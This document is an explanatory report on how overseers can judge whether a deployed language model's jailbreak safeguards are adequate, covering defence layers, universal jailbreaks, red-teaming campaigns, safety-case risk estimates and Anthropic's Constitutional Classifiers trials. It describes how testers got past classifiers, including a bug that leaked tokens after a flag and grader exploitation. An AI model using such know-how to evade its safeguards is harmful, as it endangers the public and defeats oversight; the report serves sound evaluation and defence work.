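# Judging whether undiscovered jailbreaks leave a deployed AI model adequately safeguarded

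## Jailbreaks, safeguards and who has to judge them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help they should have blocked. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer written requests and can also carry out long tasks, such as programming, on their own. Some of the skills that make them useful would also help someone break into a computer network or produce a biological weapon, so developers add safeguards. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to banning a customer's account.

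People still find jailbreaks, and nobody can show that none remain. Yet somebody has to decide whether a given model may go on sale or remain on sale. Much of the recent public evidence on that decision concerns one model, Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. A good part of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

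### What counts as a jailbreak

A model can give dangerous help without any jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes malicious requests that models answered in testing. These were refusal errors. The safeguards did not cover the requests, and anyone who asked plainly would have got the same reply. A jailbreak is something an attacker adds to make a request succeed when the plain version fails. Refusing a harmless question is also a refusal error. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, presents a safety index that measures refusal errors and resistance to jailbreaks separately. Four public tests measure how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A fifth test, which the firm made itself, measures whether the refusals hold under common methods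 of attack, and a model could do badly on it after doing well on the other four.

People also use "jailbreak" for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a security risk and publishes its own system prompts.

Software vulnerabilities are a closer comparison. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do what a program's owner forbids, and every large program has some. But Anthropic notes in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. This is probably because a vulnerability usually sits in particular lines of code, which a programmer can rewrite and test again. A jailbreak exploits the way a trained network responds to wording, and that behaviour isn't located in any single line. Developers can still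 usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but fixing one tells them little about the others.

These distinctions matter when someone claims to have "jailbroken" a model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what help the model gave and whether a plain request would have produced it anyway, which headlines rarely report.

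### One request and the layers around the model

Someone might ask a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that Fable 5 should always block, and names four layers of defence: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. The company concedes that no layer is perfect alone and relies on the combination, which security engineers call defence in depth.

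Access controls determine who may use which version of a model, before any request is made. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. As of November 2026, organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers use access controls because they often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is legitimate. A hired security tester and a criminal may both ask how to get into the same network, but only the tester has permission. However, access controls depend on what the developer knows about the customer, which may be little. When the US government barred foreign nationals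 from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Developers also can't learn from vetting an organisation what each of its employees will ask.

If our would-be extortionist has an ordinary account, the request next goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. At launch, when one of Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice of the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. They would almost certainly catch a plain demand for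 ransomware, but they might miss a disguised one. AISI's testers point out that a classifier weaker than the model it guards may fail to understand a message that the model can read.

The model then has to respond. Its developer has trained it to decline dangerous requests. Seeing the whole conversation, including any false story the user has told, can help or hurt its judgement. The refusal is a learned tendency of the same network that the attacker is trying to steer, and unusual prompting can shift it. AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. When its researchers compared models' scores on a hard science examination with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. The amount of work the developer had put into defence mattered more.

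A classifier can also check the model's answer. This catches some harmful requests that were worded innocently, because working ransomware is recognizable whatever the question was. The classifier does worse when the answer is harmless in isolation, such as one component of a larger program, or contains material that defenders and attackers both use every day.

Offline monitoring, which reviews usage after the fact, is the layer best placed to detect attacks spread over many requests. In 2025, Anthropic described running more powerful classifiers over past traffic to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find attacks of this kind. But if a user gets the model to write ransomware, they already have it by the time an analyst notices. Monitoring lets the developer close the account and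 stop the next attempt, so it protects best against harms that take an attacker many exchanges and hardly at all against those that take one.

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can run a private copy. AISI notes that basic techniques then remove the trained refusals cheaply, that the user can switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot repair a copy it does not host.

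### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock. A quiz program for schools, for example, might have safeguards that stop it from giving away answers. A narrow jailbreak would be an odd phrasing that makes it name the capital of Australia but doesn't work for the capital of Peru or for chemistry questions. A universal jailbreak would be a paragraph that brings out the correct answer when pasted in front of almost any geography question. Once pupils share that paragraph widely, the safeguard does very little in geography, even if it still works in chemistry.

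Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, the most worrying kind must elicit detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions within a domain. AISI uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and adds that those it has found elicit answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his AISI team's work, Davies describes a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly through a harmful process with many steps, and contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once.

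Breadth matters so much because of the number of steps in a project. Someone who needs help at twenty of them gets little from a jailbreak that works at one. A narrow jailbreak may also not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic, which is judging its own product, argues that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 up to the end of June 2026 reached only the safety margin or a little beyond it, and so released help that was unlikely to do harm. This reasoning is generally sound, but a single output can be grave enough by itself, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this exception.

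### Why nobody can prove that none is left

Failed attempts to jailbreak a model cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, because they cover so little of what a user could type. Language models read text in pieces about the size of a short word or a syllable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only twenty pieces, and real prompts can run to many thousands. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes a large test campaign on Anthropic's defences in which testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. Skilled testers choose their prompts deliberately, so their failures are much stronger evidence than the fraction of prompts tried would suggest. But attackers also choose deliberately, and they may search where the testers did not. A logical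 proof covering every prompt would need an exact definition of dangerous help, which is hard to give because the information that distinguishes a defender's request from an attacker's is often not in the text.

The model and its safeguards also change after testing. Within three weeks of Fable 5's release, Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier for it. In August it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier follows to let more harmless work through, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that biology blocks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5.1 followed in September, with safeguards that let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. A test result from June therefore covers only the model and safeguards in place in June. Some of the later changes closed gaps and others deliberately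 loosened restrictions, and either kind can have effects that nobody has yet looked for.

Attackers also improve. Davies reports that each time the defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. The campaign that CNAS describes had produced its encouraging result by January 2026, but in February AISI developed a new method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CNAS explains that until then, attackers had struggled with closed models because they could not inspect the internal parameters. Old methods do stop working. 0DIN, a firm that runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, tested known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models in turn and found that 130 still worked on the first, 91 on the second and 11 on the third. These counts cover only jailbreaks that somebody had already found.

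Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 called it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that it suspected no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance, and that testers would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The statement helped Anthropic's case against the government, but that is not a reason for caution, because the company had said much the same before the dispute began. By September it was making a more limited claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

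AISI's record supports the same conclusion, and AISI has no product to sell. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, in minutes for some and only after hours of expert work for others. That finding is now widely repeated, but it covers only models released up to October 2025. The published result for Fable 5 is weaker. At launch, Anthropic said only that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. In July, in tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with any attack it ran, but broke two other leading models cheaply. AISI can also test only the models it is given. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported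 that the institute had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first such omission for an Anthropic model. The record therefore gives strong reason to expect that determined experts will get past a model's safeguards, but it does not establish this for every model now on sale.

### The overseers and their two errors

Most of the people who must decide whether a model's safeguards suffice cannot test them personally. They are called overseers here. A minister may have to decide whether to restrict a model, a regulator whether to open a case, and a company's board whether to approve a release. A judge may have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and a bank or hospital group whether to build the model into its services. The evidence they receive is confusing even to specialists. Davies remarks that developers' documents, academic papers and social media posts seem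 to point in different directions. He traces part of the confusion to real differences in how well safeguards work, since the same model may resist requests about biological weapons for hours and other harmful requests for only minutes. Sources that seem to conflict can therefore each be accurate about the safeguards they describe.

Overseers can err by leaving a dangerous model available or by withdrawing a useful one without cause. A dangerous model may let someone do serious damage that would otherwise have been beyond them. Unjustified withdrawal also harms people, including defenders who use such models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier, instead of starting with a very broad one, would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Customers complain the day a model disappears, but an attack may never be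 traced to the model used in it, so an overseer who relies on complaints will lean towards leaving models available.

Anthropic's argument about the second error is that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if every developer had to meet that standard. This is hard to dispute on the evidence so far. A test that every model fails cannot distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. It does not follow that a model with only narrow jailbreaks is safe enough, or that every model must be released in some form. An overseer can accept Anthropic's argument and still hold that certain abilities should stay off general sale until safeguards improve. Anthropic took that position in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

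## What counts as adequate when no safeguard is perfect

"Adequate" has to mean something less than perfect. Testers can check whether safeguards are adequate only after someone specifies the harm to prevent, the attacker to stop, the level of protection required, and the evidence that would show that level has been met. Two people can agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about its safety because one is considering attacks by a casual teenage user and the other is considering attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

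### Filling in the blanks

The harm is probably the easiest part to quantify. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, Anthropic's confidential draft of an American AI law would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics may find those figures far too high, but they have specific thresholds to dispute.

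Attackers differ in skill, money and patience. When AISI studied whether models help with fraud, its researchers wrote each scenario for people without technical skills, for skilled individuals and for organised groups. In more than 20,000 tests on 14 models, they graded whether a fraudster could use the answer directly and whether it was more useful than a basic web search. The second criterion checks for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. A jailbreak that produces only what a web search would find gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

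Developers can be vague about how much protection is required. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The objection is fair, because outsiders can hardly catch a company breaking a promise when the company also decides what counts as sufficient.

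A hypothetical claim might be that, over the next six months, a person with no training in biology and less than $30,000 will need at least 200 hours to get a certain model's help with a biological weapon. A tester who gets that help in ten hours would disprove the claim. If skilled testers try for 300 hours and fail, that is some evidence for it.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a procedure for arguing that safeguards are adequate. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. In AISI's example, a usage rule forbidding customers to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement on the developer that its safeguards prevent them. Next, the developer lists its safeguards, including any that keep the others working over time. It then gathers evidence, for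 instance by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. AISI wants outsiders to produce some of this evidence or check it. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also plans when to test again. Finally, it argues from the evidence and the plan that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. Ideally, it shows this argument to outside reviewers and publishes a redacted version.

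The developer still chooses the requirement, so a company could follow all five steps and end up with a weak standard. But the standard would be openly stated, so an overseer could reject it without having to dispute any test results.

### From testers' hours to yearly risk

If a red team reports that it took forty hours to get past a model's safeguards, it isn't obvious whether that is good or bad news. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows one way to find out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adopts this definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard and proposes to justify releases by showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

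The simplest safety case is that the model lacks the skill to do harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that this argument has failed, so the case depends on the safeguards. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than some threshold, T, to the harm expected each year, which it might measure in deaths or money. It considers attackers who are novices, with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

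The developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. Red-team members try to get the model to answer them while being timed, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards. Each tester's work yields a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Repeated account bans would disrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded hours. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the testing period.

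In the next step, the developer works out how far this delay deters people. Take an attacker who needs 100 answers and can make use of five a day (the figures are invented). Without safeguards, the attacker has all 100 after 20 days. If getting them past the safeguards costs another 30 days of work, the attacker reaches only on day 50 the chance of success that an unprotected model would have given on day 20. Some attackers will have given up by then. The yearly risk is

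R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage that a successful attempt does. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards stretch *p(t)*, so that the same chance of success takes longer to reach. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, subtracts the second figure from the first, and compares the difference with T.

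The only direct measurements are the testers' hours and the grades of the answers they obtained. Tests of the unprotected model's abilities feed into *p(t)*, but experts have to translate a test score into a real person's chance of success. They also have to estimate how much time an attacker would save by using methods that are illegal for the testers to try. The number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI all come from surveys of experts, partly because researchers can't recruit would-be attackers and observe when they give up. Unlike these estimates, T is a choice that depends on how much risk the public should bear.

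The formula also misses cases where the assistant tempts more people to try or makes a successful attack more destructive, because it uses the same *a* and *D* with and without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can make each one conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Their evidence for most of this is expert assessment.

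### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 people a year want to use a model to cause serious harm. If a jailbreak takes an hour, 60 per cent of them persist, compared with 5 per cent if it takes fifty hours. Of those who persist, 1 per cent cause a harm that they could not have caused without the model. The expected number of harms is 200 × 0.60 × 0.01, or 1.2 a year, with the one-hour jailbreak, and 200 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year, with the fifty-hour jailbreak. An overseer who had set a limit of 0.5 a year would reject safeguards that take an hour to jailbreak and accept those that take fifty.

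The testers supplied only the one hour and the fifty hours. Changing one guess at a time gives these results:

| Guess changed | Harms a year, one-hour jailbreak | Harms a year, fifty-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 would-be attackers, not 200 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 30% persist for fifty hours, not 5% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% of those who persist cause harm, not 1% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
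| 10% of those who persist for fifty hours cause harm, not 1% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Three of these changes push the stronger safeguards over the limit, and one brings the weaker safeguards under it. The last row is especially important because people who will spend fifty hours on a jailbreak are probably more determined than the rest, and perhaps more able, so delay may mainly deter people who would have failed anyway.

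The comparison between the two sets of safeguards is more reliable than either figure alone. If there were ten times as many attackers, both figures would rise tenfold, but the stronger safeguards would still prevent eleven-twelfths of the harm. That proportion depends only on guesses that affect the two cases differently, such as how many people persist for fifty hours. An overseer can therefore put more trust in a claim that new safeguards cut the risk by a large factor than in a claim that the risk is 0.1.

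The estimate also needs to account for sharing, since someone who spends fifty hours finding a jailbreak may post it online. If anyone can then get it to work within an hour, and the developer needs a month to fix it, the year has eleven months at the lower rate of harm and one at the higher rate. That single leak raises the expected total to about 0.19 harms, nearly double the original estimate. Whether a total is acceptable also depends on how bad each harm is. An expected 0.1 harms a year may be tolerable if the harm is a costly theft, but would not be if it were a pandemic.

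### Keeping the argument true after release

Clymer and colleagues deal with leaks by having the developer's red team keep testing after release. The team may search the internet and even buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They call this deadline arbitrary, but they simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release to check that it is short enough. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to turn the model's help into an attack. That figure depends on the example's parameters, so an overseer can't use it to judge any particular model.

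A month would be much too slow if an attacker could do great damage within days. The authors acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats to future work. Their method is therefore better suited to threats that require a long laboratory project than to a cyberattack that needs one working piece of code.

The safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on. Its evidence is the developer's own procedures and the lack of any outsider likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can leave them off itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its own Risk Report, where it also downgraded a verdict it had given in February.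 Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so the exposure was more limited than one might assume from the number. Still, no red team would have found the gap by attacking the public product.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right as long as people use the model to find out which guesses matter. OpenAI is similarly cautious. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls safety cases for training new models an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

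### Three standards of adequacy

Clymer and colleagues set an absolute limit, T, on the risk that the assistant adds compared with a world without it, whatever other companies do. This standard directly addresses possible harm to the public, and a careless competitor can't loosen it. But it depends on all the guesses in the invented example, and on a value of T that governments and companies have not agreed on. Enforcing it against one company can also be futile if attackers move to an equally capable rival.

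Anthropic gave a related reason for abandoning a purely absolute standard. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This conclusion suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

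The second standard is how much risk a model adds beyond that from other available models. If a rival model of equal ability can already be jailbroken in an hour, most of the 1.2 harms in the invented example will happen anyway, and withdrawing one more model would mainly inconvenience honest users. But every developer can reason this way at once. If five models with equally weak safeguards are on sale, withdrawing any one of them prevents almost nothing, so each meets the standard even though together they make all 1.2 harms possible. The comparison also requires knowing how well rivals' safeguards work, which rival developers may not disclose.

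OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this argument. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on "marginal risk analysis", it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what benefits justify continuing. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These conditions make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk it can accept.

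A minimum bar requires certain known defences, or defences at least as strong as a named example. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", from 2025, and to maintain red-teaming, access controls and payments to outsiders who report flaws. FAR.AI has proposed another bar, the Minimal Standard. Such a bar is the easiest of these standards to enforce because an inspector can check it without estimating risk, including how many people want to make a weapon. However, a model can meet the bar and still be dangerous, especially if it is much more capable than the models the bar was set for, or if attackers have improved since then.

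An overseer can use more than one of these standards. A minimum bar works well as a condition for deployment, and an absolute limit makes most sense for harms so large that even a rough estimate can be enough to decide. The added-risk comparison is better for choosing a remedy than for granting approval, because it predicts what would happen if this one model were removed.

None of the three includes the burden on legitimate users unless somebody adds it. Suppose that the stronger safeguards in the invented example block two million harmless requests a year. They prevent 1.1 expected harms, so they block about 1.8 million harmless requests for each harm prevented. That would be absurd if the harm were a stolen credit card but easily justified if it were an epidemic. Safeguards also use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)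 puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". Anthropic says its Risk Reports will explain whether benefits justify the risks it identifies. It also exempts some trusted users from the classifiers to reduce the burden of blocking, which makes safety depend more heavily on whether Anthropic was right to trust them.

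### Which attackers developers plan for

Most of Anthropic's promised protections are aimed at attackers of limited means. Anthropic now treats its ASL-3 deployment standard as a floor, and describes it as primarily concerned with chemical and biological weapons and with people of "relatively modest resources and expertise". The first threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known kinds of weapon. At that threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation that individuals and fairly small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

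Anthropic promises less than it recommends, and the gap is wider for stronger attackers. A second threshold covers models that could help a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, develop new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make even such teams unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request. It explicitly mentions teams backed by leading states only in its recommendations for a later threshold, at which AI could automate the work of large research teams.

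Anthropic acknowledged in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it might in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its tests could simulate. It set out to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined, and reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded for its biological weapons classifiers. This is real progress, but matching bounty hunters does not show that the method can match a state laboratory.

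A safety case built around novices is also a poor fit for skilled scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their intentions are unclear from this wording, but a scientist needs help with fewer steps than a novice and can spot a wrong answer. A delay estimated for novices may therefore overstate how well the safeguards protect against scientists.

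None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks as such, although the public dispute over Fable 5 was largely about them. Anthropic says its Usage Policy deals with risks outside the framework. OpenAI does have a threshold for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical", the first OpenAI model at that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It doesn't specify who the attacker is. An attacker's own skill matters less with a model that needs so little guidance, so a safety case that assumes unskilled attackers will be slow becomes harder to defend.

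Jailbreak safeguards give no protection if someone steals the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. An overseer worried about a hostile government therefore needs evidence about the developer's security and staff, which testing prompts cannot provide.

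## What it shows when testers find no jailbreak

Overseers are likely to hear that testers spent many hours on a model and found no universal jailbreak. A short calculation shows how often attackers might still find one. It relies on assumptions that don't hold in real testing, and the published trials show how much that can matter.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each hour of testing has the same small chance, p, of turning up a universal jailbreak, and that no hour affects another. The chance that a single hour turns up nothing is 1 − p, so the chance that n hours all turn up nothing is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising an empty search becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line where the result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

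(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate after n independent failures, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and medical researchers use it too. If none of 600 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, the true rate of bad reactions is probably below 3/600, or one in 200.

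After 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the upper bound is 3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 333 hours. At that rate, attackers as skilled as the testers might succeed about 30 times in 10,000 hours, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero. The 30 successes could also all be the same jailbreak, but if its finder published it, other attackers could use it too.

Testing alone can hardly bring the upper limit on the risk low enough to be reassuring. Suppose an overseer wants 95 per cent confidence that attackers with 10,000 hours have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak. Testers would need to work for about 584,000 hours without finding one, which is equivalent to nearly 300 people working full-time for a year.

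### How far an empty search should change a belief

The rule of three ignores whatever the overseer knew before the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, takes it into account. Say the overseer starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and that testers would need 500 hours on average to find it. They would then miss it for 1,000 hours with probability e^(−1,000/500), or about 0.135. If there is no such jailbreak, they are certain to find nothing. The chance that one exists, given the empty search, is

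(0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12

If the jailbreak would take 5,000 hours to find on average, testers who search for 1,000 hours miss it with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Finding nothing then lowers the belief that it exists only from 50 to 45 per cent. So 1,000 hours of unsuccessful testing can be strong evidence that there is no jailbreak or almost none, depending on how hard the jailbreak would be to find.

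A starting point of 50 per cent is also generous to developers, given that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested up to October 2025. Someone impressed by that record might start at 95 per cent:

| Belief before the test | After 1,000 empty hours, if a jailbreak takes 500 hours to find | After 1,000 empty hours, if it takes 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 45% |
| 95% | 72% | 94% |

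Nobody knows the average search time in advance, but an empty search is also evidence about that. Suppose the overseer starts with a 50 per cent chance that a jailbreak exists and considers average search times of 500 and 5,000 hours equally likely. After the test, the chance that a jailbreak exists is about 32 per cent. If one exists, the chance that it takes an average of 5,000 hours to find has risen from 50 to 86 per cent. So an empty search is generally better evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find than that there are none. Evidence that they are hard to find is still useful to a developer whose safety case depends on delaying attackers.

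### Why one hour of testing is not like another

Both calculations treat hours as independent and interchangeable. But a tester who spends 50 hours refining one idea has made something closer to one attempt than 50. If 20 people spent the 1,000 hours and each pursued a single idea, a cautious analyst would set n at 20. The ceiling on the share of such people who would succeed is then about 14 per cent, so as many as 28 of 200 comparable attackers might succeed. Even 20 may be too high if the testers had all read the same papers and tried the same ideas.

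Counting attempts instead of hours makes the result sound better without improving it. If testers made 100,000 attempts in those 1,000 hours, the ceiling is one success in about 33,000 attempts, which at 100 attempts an hour is still one per 333 hours. An attacker whose software makes thousands of attempts an hour would reach 33,000 much sooner, although automated attempts may be less inventive.

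The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the tester's skill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming of several versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against an older version, and those who found them reported taking 27 hours on average. All the testers together sent 695,000 queries. At the pace of a later trial in the same paper, that would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. The 1,500-hour figure is the right one for predicting what a similar group of testers would find, but a gifted attacker may need only 27 hours.

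Testers in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, sent a later version 569,000 queries and found five serious weaknesses but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. An overseer who saw only the bounty result would not have known about these jailbreaks.

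Adaptive attackers, who revise their methods based on how the target responds, have broken defences that previously had near-zero reported failure rates.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic's first large trial of these classifiers took place in 2024. The company trained them from a "constitution", written rules about which content to allow and which to block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model used the rules to generate many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learned from those. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

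Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated the estimate using participants' own reports, which they warn may have inflated it.

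The participants submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that the model gave without safeguards. At the full level of detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair in a study of how well they work. An overseer judging a product should count it, because an attacker can use the answer whichever part of the system let it through.

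The payment rules and the grading also affected the result. Participants earned their money once an answer reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced them. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, for example with answers long enough to match its checklist. The scores probably overstate how useful many of these answers were, but exploiting the grader also took effort away from attacking the safeguards.

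The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then used a smaller model to build an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time with the new classifiers and 86 per cent of the time without them. The prompts were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the classifiers.

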